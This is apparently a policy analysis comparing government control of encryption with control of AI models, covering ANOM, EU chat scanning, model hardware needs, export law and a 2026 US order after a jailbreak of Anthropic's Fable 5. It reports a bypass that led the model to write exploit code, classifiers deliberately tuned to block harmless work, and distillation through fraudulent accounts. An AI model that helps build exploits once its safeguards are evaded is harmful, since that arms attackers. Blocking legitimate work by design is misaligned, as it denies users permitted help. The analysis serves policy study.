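The FBI secretly ran the ANOM phone service itself. After US authorities shut down Phantom Secure, an earlier phone company, in 2018, one of its former distributors offered the bureau a new product he was developing. The FBI arranged for every message to be copied to a server it could read. Criminals in more than 100 countries bought about 12,000 of the phones, and by June 2021 police had read 27 million messages and arrested more than 800 people.

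According to FBI court filings, ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users before police acted against Sky ECC in March 2021 to about 9,000 three months later. Those users had moved to another service that police controlled, which was unusual. When police took down Ghost, a smaller network, in 2024, Europol said criminals had responded to the earlier operations by spreading across many less-established and custom-built tools. Each takeover gave police months of messages and led to years of court cases, but it did not give them lasting control over how criminals communicate.

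### Apple's store in China

China limited access to encryption through Apple's app store. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's internet traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, which can get round China's blocks on foreign websites. In July 2017 Apple began removing VPN apps from its Chinese store if their makers had no government licence, and it later told US senators that it had removed 674 that year. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram on the orders of China's internet regulator. Apple said it had to follow local law even when it disagreed.

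Most of the VPN makers were beyond the reach of Chinese officials, but Apple makes and sells huge numbers of phones in China, and iPhone owners there can normally get apps only through Apple. An iPhone owner with an Apple account registered abroad could still download the VPN apps after their removal, and installed copies kept working for people who could get round the network blocks. Removal mainly stops people who have not yet installed the apps and will not go to much trouble to get them.

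### Scanning messages on the device

Client-side scanning would check messages on the user's own phone before the app encrypts them. In its simplest form, the software compares a fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known child abuse images and reports any match. To find new images, or grooming (adults approaching children to abuse them), it has to interpret pictures and conversations, which leads to more mistakes. Apple announced a system for scanning photos being uploaded to iCloud in August 2021 but abandoned it the next year after security researchers and privacy groups objected.

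In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to search for abuse material. The EU's member states reached a common position in November 2025, only after Denmark, which was chairing their talks, made the scanning voluntary, as TechRadar's *Chat Control* recounts.

Companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft voluntarily scan unencrypted messages under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament refused to extend it. In July the EU revived it until April 2028 and explicitly excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. France agreed to the text but called that exclusion "very broad" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

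Negotiators had also provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). They still disagreed about voluntary scanning. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific people, with approval in advance.

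The question of encryption reopened when Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme, according to a document leaked on 1 December 2026. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German Bar Association that this could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. On the other side, the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay", according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland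 to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026).

Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December but still disagreed on important points early that month. More than four years after the Commission's proposal, no EU law requires anyone to scan encrypted messages on the device. Even Ireland's wording would only permit scanning, so a service such as Signal could decline.

### Were the police "going dark"?

By 2011 FBI officials were warning that police were "going dark", meaning they were losing access to evidence even when a judge had approved it. Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad replied in *"Going Dark" Versus a "Golden Age for Surveillance"* (2011) that police had gained much more than they had lost. Mobile phones reveal where people are, metadata reveals their associates, and companies hold databases about almost everyone. Swire and Ahmad thought that police, if given the choice, would clearly prefer their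 powers in 2011 to those of 1990, when encryption did not hinder wiretaps, because wiretaps help in only a few investigations and the newer tools help in a great many.

*Don't Panic* (2016), a report from Harvard's Berkman Center by a group that included former intelligence officials, predicted that end-to-end encryption would not become universal, because many companies need to read users' data to sell advertising or provide features. It also expected household devices with cameras and microphones to give police new sources of evidence. Two months later, WhatsApp finished switching to end-to-end encryption, which made the first prediction look too confident, at least for messaging.

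The US courts' annual wiretap reports are the best test of the complaint. They record how often police with a court order encountered encryption, and how often they could not read the messages.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption met | Not broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Police failed to read encrypted messages in 28% of wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, up from 0.3% in 2015. The real 2025 share was probably higher, because prosecutors had not sent in data on 329 of that year's wiretaps. Without those, it is about 35%. The 2015 counts come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), which used them to argue, correctly at the time, that the problem was small.

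Motherboard noted that Comey and Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, both considered the wiretap report a poor indicator. An investigator who knows that a suspect uses an encrypted app has little reason to apply for a wiretap, so the count misses some of the lost evidence. The 58% fall in wiretaps since 2015 fits that explanation, but it has other causes too. For example, the Drug Enforcement Administration reported 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, when it was clearing a backlog.

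The figures may also exaggerate the loss. Police who cannot read a suspect's WhatsApp messages may still hear ordinary calls on the same phone and see whom the suspect contacts. Wiretaps led to the arrest of 5,633 people in 2025, up 3% from the year before, although there were 24% fewer wiretaps. The reports also leave out intelligence surveillance.

Good figures on how often encryption blocks investigators are scarce. In 2015 Amy Hess, who ran the FBI's science and technology branch, admitted that officials had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015). The FBI then told Motherboard that it had been unable to unlock about 500 of roughly 4,000 devices submitted for analysis over six months. It later claimed that it had been locked out of nearly 7,800 devices in 2017, but admitted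 in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once.

On this evidence, US police have lost much of their ability to read messages as people send them, which was not true when Swire and Ahmad wrote. Their broader argument still holds up fairly well, because location data, metadata, backups and seized phones give police much information they lacked in 1990. But these sources are not full substitutes. Metadata can show that two people spoke but not what they planned, and a phone seized after a crime can't help police prevent it.

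### What made a chokepoint work

The table compares each method with January 2000, when the United States gave up most of its control over encryption software.

| What governments controlled | Through whom | Before or after 2000? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and internet lines | Carriers | Before (1994) | Yes, but police can read less of the traffic |
| Metadata | Carriers and messaging services | Before, then expanded | Yes, with tighter legal limits |
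| A random number standard | NIST and software makers | After (2006) | No, it collapsed in 2013 |
| Locked phones | Companies that sell hacking tools | After | Yes, but police need new tools as phones change |
| Cloud backups | Apple | After | Yes in Britain, pending a court case |
| Criminals' phone networks | EncroChat, Sky ECC and the FBI's own ANOM | After (2020–21) | Months for each network |
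| VPN and messaging apps in China | Apple | After (2017) | Yes, with ways round it |
| Encrypted messages on the device | Messaging services | After (proposed 2022) | It never started |

Six of the eight came after 2000, which suggests but does not prove displacement, the movement of control from one place to another. Smartphones and cloud backups barely existed in the 1990s, and governments would probably have wanted access to them even if the export rules had survived. Dual_EC_DRBG is the clearest case of displacement, because the NSA was pursuing the same aim by other means. Who held control also changed. Export officials could refuse a licence themselves, whereas their successors often depended on Apple, which refused the FBI but removed apps for China.

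Each of the five conditions for a working chokepoint held in some of these cases and failed in others:

- There are few operators. China could block hundreds of VPN apps through Apple alone. The market for criminals' phones stopped meeting this condition when customers scattered to smaller services.
- The operators are within reach of the law. Apple does business in Britain and withdrew its encrypted backups there. The first British notice also covered users in other countries, but Britain could not sustain that against US opposition.
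- The operator can see what people are doing. Carriers know who is calling whom because they have to connect the call. Signal can't read its users' messages and keeps almost no records about them.
- The substitutes are poor. When CALEA passed, an encrypted telephone cost about $1,000 and worked only if the other person had one too. Dual_EC_DRBG failed this test, since the same standard included three other generators, all of them faster.
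- People keep needing the operator's service. EncroChat's customers relied on its servers for every message, and police used those servers to infect their phones. An iPhone owner in China who had already installed Signal no longer needed Apple's store to run it.

A chokepoint can lose most of its value even when only some of these conditions fail. US carriers are still few, subject to US law and necessary to anyone with a mobile phone. But they cannot read encrypted messages, and free apps have become good substitutes for ordinary calls and texts.

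## How far does the encryption comparison hold for AI models?

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but they can be much harder to run. A small model runs on a good laptop, so the history of encryption is a fairly close guide to how it will spread. The largest models need data-centre chips, which gives governments a chokepoint they never had over encryption. This chokepoint probably weakens within a few years for any given ability, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models.

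### The case for the comparison

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods, which officials can trace, but badly on software, which anyone can copy. On this view, weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. Gomes still thinks governments can control AI through chips rather than weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski draw a similar lesson from the 1990s and add that expertise moves with people, who can take it to whichever country pays best. They also suggest satellite navigation as another precedent. The United States could deny GPS to other countries in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. This precedent fits closed models better, since their users depend on a service that someone else can switch off.

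Commentators revived the encryption comparison in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand* (2026) argued that officials can count missiles and track aircraft but have rarely contained software for long. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the software security company Corgea, recalled the activists who printed the RSA encryption algorithm on T-shirts, but accepted that a model offered as a service has a chokepoint. A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association of IT professionals, likewise treated the power to withdraw access as new; nobody could have withdrawn access to the encryption program PGP in the 1990s.

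The encryption dispute also bears on which models governments should try to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts a narrow standard, which would restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already get, with a broad one, which would restrict any model with a dangerous ability. The Clinton administration took something like the broad approach to encryption, since its licensing rules disregarded what foreign companies already sold. Hoefer thinks there is still a serious argument for that approach, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. The narrow standard is also harder to apply, since officials would have to know what every rival model can do.

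### How much hardware a model needs

A model's weights (also called parameters) have to be in memory while it runs. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often train with 16 bits per weight and then compress the model by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

| Number of weights | 16 bits each | 4 bits each | 2 bits each |
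|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.75 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | 250 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 700 GB |

A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory and leaves room for other programs. Kimi K3 is slightly too big for eight AI chips with 192 GB each, which have 1.536 TB between them. Its files take up about 1.56 TB, partly because Moonshot keeps some of the weights at 16 bits and the 4-bit weights come with extra scaling factors. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud*, a guide from a company that rents out chips, the eight chips fall about 25 GB short. Eight newer chips with 288 GB each are enough, and AMD (2026), which makes such chips, published a working set-up on the day the weights came out.

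Most of K3's layers contain 896 "experts", of which the model uses 16 for each token, according to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*. So only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at once. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

Ordinary server memory is cheaper than the memory on AI chips but much slower. In *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a Hugging Face user proposed running K3 on an old two-processor server. AMD's breakdown of K3's files implies that the server would have to read about 137 GB of weights for each token. A server of that type reads at most about 410 GB a second, so without a graphics chip it would produce at most three tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens would take almost four days.

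Renting is a more practical way to run K3. In November 2026 Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for a machine with eight of the 288 GB chips, a low rate for rentals that it may interrupt. That is about $1,300 a day, which many criminal groups could afford. Most people would find it cheaper to use someone else's copy, though. Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3* lists an API price of $15 per million tokens of output, so the rented machine would have to produce about 1,000 tokens a second to match it, ignoring the API's charge for input. One person usually cannot keep a machine that busy the way a company with many users can.

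The encryption program PGP, by contrast, ran on the home computers of the early 1990s and gave individual users the same protection as a large company.

### How quickly the hardware gap is closing

The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen fast. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, with about 40-fold typical for mid-range tests. These figures end in 2025, so they don't show whether prices have kept falling at the same rate.

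Compression also reduces the hardware a model needs. quochuydev's *Kimi K2.5* lists a version of that earlier trillion-parameter Moonshot model that takes about 247 GB, down from 1.09 TB. The rental company Vast.ai offers *Kimi K3* in 1-bit and 2-bit versions that run on one machine. But even at 1 bit per weight, K3 would need 350 GB, more than ten times the memory of a good laptop, and Moonshot had already made the easiest savings by training it to work at 4 bits.

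Strong abilities are therefore more likely to reach laptops through new small models than through compressed large ones. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family, which its Chinese developer released in February 2026 with compressed versions and instructions for running them locally. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make this fairly easy.

A rough calculation suggests that a laptop version might follow a closed model's release by roughly one to three years. K3's weights need about 100 times as much memory as those of a 27-billion-parameter model. If the memory needed for a given ability fell as fast as Epoch's prices did, it would shrink 100-fold in about 15 months at the typical rate, and in eight months to just over two years across the full range. The estimate adds AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models. It could easily be wrong. The true delay may be longer, because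 prices also fell as chips became cheaper and companies served users more efficiently. It may also be shorter for narrow skills that developers deliberately train into small models.

There is a trend in the other direction, as newer models get much of their ability from long reasoning and people increasingly run many copies at once as agents. K3 always reasons before it answers, at maximum effort unless the user changes the setting, and Moonshot used maximum effort for all the scores it published. Long tasks take up memory as well as time. By AMD's figures, a million-token conversation adds about 15 GB to each of the eight chips. The machine would have room for about six more conversations of that length, not counting the memory the software itself needs. Running 100 agents with conversations that long would take more than a dozen machines.

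Hyperstack, another rental company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to run K3 efficiently, and the set-ups in NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* use between 16 and 48. In the British and American test of a simulated network attack, K3 could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The owner of an old server producing three tokens a second has the same model but could not use it as the testers did. So the hardware gap is closing for capabilities that models had a year or two ago, but getting the most from a current model takes more computing power than before.

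### What more computing power would not change

Some other differences between AI and encryption make control easier. A competent programmer with a textbook could write a new encryption program, which is why so many foreign products appeared in the 1990s. Training a leading AI model takes a data centre full of advanced chips. Gretzinger, in *The Chip, Not the Code*, accepts that people can run and adapt open weights anywhere, beyond the reach of any one state, but points out that they cannot train a new frontier model that way. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which all fifty top-ranked models came from the United States or China. The supply of strong new open-weight models therefore depends on a few companies and on whether the US and Chinese governments let them publish.

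Models also go out of date, while good ciphers last for decades. Browsers still use AES, a cipher that the US government adopted in 2001. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model for only a month or so before K3 overtook it. Containing a new model for six months therefore has some value, because it is no longer the best available when it gets out. But an old model doesn't become less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run hacking campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems and default passwords. An outdated model will still be able to do that as long as organisations leave these weaknesses unfixed.

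Other differences make AI harder to control. With encryption, governments wanted information, and they could often get it from a backup, a seized phone or a carrier's records. With AI, they mostly want to prevent harmful acts, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Evidence found afterwards may help convict the attacker, but it does not undo the attack.

The number of users also matters less for AI models than for encryption. The NSA could tolerate PGP while few people used it, but a hacker can do harm with a model even if nobody else adopts it. Making a product inconvenient to get, as the export controls did, is a weak defence against a few determined people.

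Encryption protects its users as soon as they turn it on, whereas a model that can find security flaws protects people only if someone uses it to find the flaws and then fixes them. In July 2025, for example, Google's Big Sleep agent examined SQLite, a widely used database program, and found a critical flaw that only attackers had known about. Developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. But organisations with old systems and few security staff may face better-equipped attackers without gaining much themselves. The argument that everyone needs access is therefore weaker for these models than it was for encryption, although it still partly applies to defenders who can use them well.

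AI companies are also more divided over open weights than US software companies were over the encryption controls, which almost all of them opposed. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others published a joint statement supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading closed-model developers did not sign it at first, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing against Chinese open-weight models in Washington that week. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the administration left open-weight models out of its risk review partly because of a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association, which represents startups.

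### Are weights speech?

Bernstein and Junger persuaded appeals courts that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program. Whether it also protects model weights is an open question. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argued that limits on AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption. But it accepted that real cybersecurity risks may justify some regulation.

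The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. MIT Press could print PGP's source code as a book, but K3's weights would fill more than 900 million pages, at one character per weight and 3,000 characters a page, and even an expert could not tell what the model does by reading them. Weights are more like object code, the ones and zeros that a computer makes from source code before running it. The appeals court in Bernstein's case explicitly left object code out of its ruling.

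Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game only because nobody reads its object code. The First Amendment would also apply to publishing weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

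A February 2026 ruling mostly supports Rozenshtein. The company Defense Distributed had sued over a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the person claiming protection shows that the particular use expresses or communicates ideas (Krause, 2026). Courts have to consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they communicated.

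Krause also read the older cases more narrowly than many campaigners do. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on evidence that cryptographers actually used source code to explain their ideas and check each other's. The court in Junger's case went further and protected all source code because it could be used that way. In 2001 another court held that even object code can be speech between programmers, but upheld a ban on a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did. A ban on publishing dangerous weights could survive on the same grounds even if judges decided that weights are speech.

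Under Krause's test, a researcher who shares weights so colleagues can study how a model works would probably have a better case than a company that publishes them for people to run. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and the court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

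### The exemption for published software

For now, the export rules protect open weights better than the Constitution does. The rules generally do not apply to published software or technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen met this definition automatically, which is why the 2025 control on weights did not cover them. A model might not qualify if its licence limited who could share copies.

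Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exemption as an expression of First Amendment values, but the exemption is only a regulation, and the Commerce Department could narrow it. The department did this in 1996 by keeping electronic copies of encryption software under export control even after publication. If it did the same to weights, the courts would probably have to decide whether weights are speech. A narrower rule would not affect copies already abroad, including every copy of K3 downloaded outside the United States.

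The government could instead try to stop Americans from using foreign weights, perhaps under its sanctions powers. Those powers do not extend to "informational materials", such as books and films. A company that sued over the June 2026 order has argued that the term includes AI models, but this is untested.

Comparing weights to object code also creates a problem for the government. Under the US "deemed export" rule, giving source code or controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, but the rule excludes object code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that weights probably count as technology, so the rule would cover them. A company could reply that if weights are too much like object code to be speech, the deemed export rule shouldn't cover them either.

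### Large and small models

Once a model that fits on a laptop is public, governments can do about as much to stop people from running it as they could with PGP. Removing it from a repository or cloud service would inconvenience casual users, but anyone with a copy could keep running it. A rule for such a model has to apply before release or address the harm people do with it. Many people will still use hosted models because they are better or easier to use, and controls on hosting services will affect those users.

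A model the size of K3 gives governments more time after a leak, because anyone who wants to use it heavily must own or rent expensive chips. This could restrict a criminal group that has to rent, but it is little help against a foreign government or a company with its own data centre. This extra time ends when a laptop-sized model can do the same thing. That model may come from a different developer and share none of K3's weights, so a government that only tracked copies of K3 would miss it.

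## Can control of the running service replace control of the weights?

A company that runs a model as a service can filter customers' requests, limit how much they use it, choose who gets access and switch it off. In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict two of the world's most capable models, and their developer took them offline worldwide within hours. But this kind of control depends on keeping the weights contained, so it cannot replace control of the weights. Once other firms have the weights, no single operator can shut the model off. Customers can also transfer the model's abilities to their own models by training them on its answers.

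### What the operator of a model can do

Every request to a closed model goes through its operator's servers, where the operator can check it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes using classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for requests or answers that could help a cyberattack. When they find one, they block the response, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people doing legitimate work.

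Users can sometimes get past the safeguards by wording a request in an unusual way, which is called jailbreaking. A jailbreak can be narrow, unlocking one specific behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Anthropic therefore also looks for misuse after the fact. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it can then ban accounts or retrain the classifiers.

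An operator can also offer the same weights at several levels of access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are one underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with full safeguards. It offers Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending software against attack. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Restricting access this way depends on keeping the weights secret, since anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards and end up with something close to Mythos 5.

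### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by midnight. Its other models stayed available.

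Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. With the government's help it trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. It made four commitments:

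- to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic said these were partly a continuation of existing work. It is unclear which of them, if any, the government demanded. US officials had said only that they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns.

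### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

Both sides agree on what started the dispute. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In his account, the order was a reluctant last resort after officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

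Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. It tested eight other models on the one vulnerability that Fable 5 had written a demonstration for, and all eight produced the same result. They included Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model. Anthropic also said that government testers at CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

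Anthropic's account has more evidence behind it, although the company had an obvious interest in the outcome and CAISI's opinion comes to us through Anthropic. The comparison shows that the bypass had not yet given anyone a new ability, but not how far a skilled attacker could have taken it with more time, which is presumably what worried officials.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

US export rules usually work through published lists of goods and technologies. An is-informed letter is quicker because it lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first publishing a rule. Officials had sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that they had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

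The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review calls this odd, because the order covered foreigners from every country and officials did not explain which military-intelligence uses they meant. Officials also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

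A more basic problem is whether someone who sends a model a question and gets an answer has received an export. The order covered sending the models abroad and "releasing" them to foreigners inside the country, which would count as a deemed export. Rozenshtein considers three things officials might have been trying to control.

- **The weights.** These are the best fit for export law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
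- **Particular outputs.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. But the department named whole models in its letter, and it did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to produce.
- **Any use of the running model.** Anthropic understood the order this way, and this is the hardest reading to defend.

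Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. The Bureau's 2025 control on weights also did not cover API access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

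The department could reply that access is equivalent to release because a rival with enough of the model's answers can copy its abilities through distillation. This argument probably wouldn't work, according to Harvard Law Review, because the deemed export rule excludes object code even though an engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer probably isn't a controlled release just because it could be used for distillation.

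A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little chance to test its theory. In 2000, the government similarly relaxed its encryption rules before judges could rehear Bernstein's case.

### The missing standard

Critics objected most strongly to how the government acted. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the department had given no notice and published no criteria for deciding when a model was too dangerous. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because it was arbitrary and took effect only after customers had begun to rely on the model. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability, which made some people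 suspect a political motive. Anthropic had spent months in a dispute over limits on military use with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk.

The government replied that it had faced an urgent danger and a company that would not act. A Commerce Department spokesman said after the partial release that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The government's reasons may justify stepping in, but other developers can't learn from them what level of risk would lead to another order. Officials have a good reason to keep some details secret, since developers could train a model to pass a published test of hacking ability. But officials could still publish the process and the grounds for appeal.

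Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism. After the order, the company began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, though the scale would be used to judge these same companies. They would score each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the June bypass would score low on the first point.

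R Street also argued that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit. But the order worked very quickly as a complete ban, because officials needed to reach only one company. It failed as a ban on foreigners alone, and a US citizen could always have passed the model's answers to someone abroad.

### Officials as gatekeepers

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared to rule out this kind of intervention. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review. The review could last up to 30 days, cut from a planned 90 after companies complained. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary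 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The order also explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

The government soon had a say over releases anyway. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially released, OpenAI said it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had approved. The administration had asked it to. Stratfor reports that OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wider release, but that the company said such a process should not become the long-term norm.

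In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since a company might release a model without formal approval and still let officials choose its first customers.

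The administration finished its review framework in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that it asks companies to share previews of powerful models before releasing them to the public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary in name only. After the June order, a developer that declined a review would have had to consider what the Commerce Department might do next. Just Security pointed out that companies often have selfish reasons to volunteer, and expected both the industry and the White House to gain power from the arrangement.

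Trump's AI framework largely excludes open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports a clause saying that the framework does not restrict open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a broader exemption for any open-weight model from a US company. If Hess is right, an American developer can avoid review by publishing its weights, even though publication is the only kind of release that can't be reversed. Chinese developers have no reason to volunteer for review either. Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that Washington was still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models. Kyle Chan thought the administration seemed to fear a small group of dominant closed-model companies more than Chinese competition.

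Most outsiders have not been able to read the framework. In September, a coalition from the left and right called for its publication, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to the big developers but had mostly left out open-source ones. That month the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. In early November the administration refused to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The objection to the June order, that nobody outside knows the standard, now applies to the system that followed it.

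### How abilities leak through the service

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose some of their value, because others can train their own models on its model's outputs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why a per-account limit would not have stopped them.

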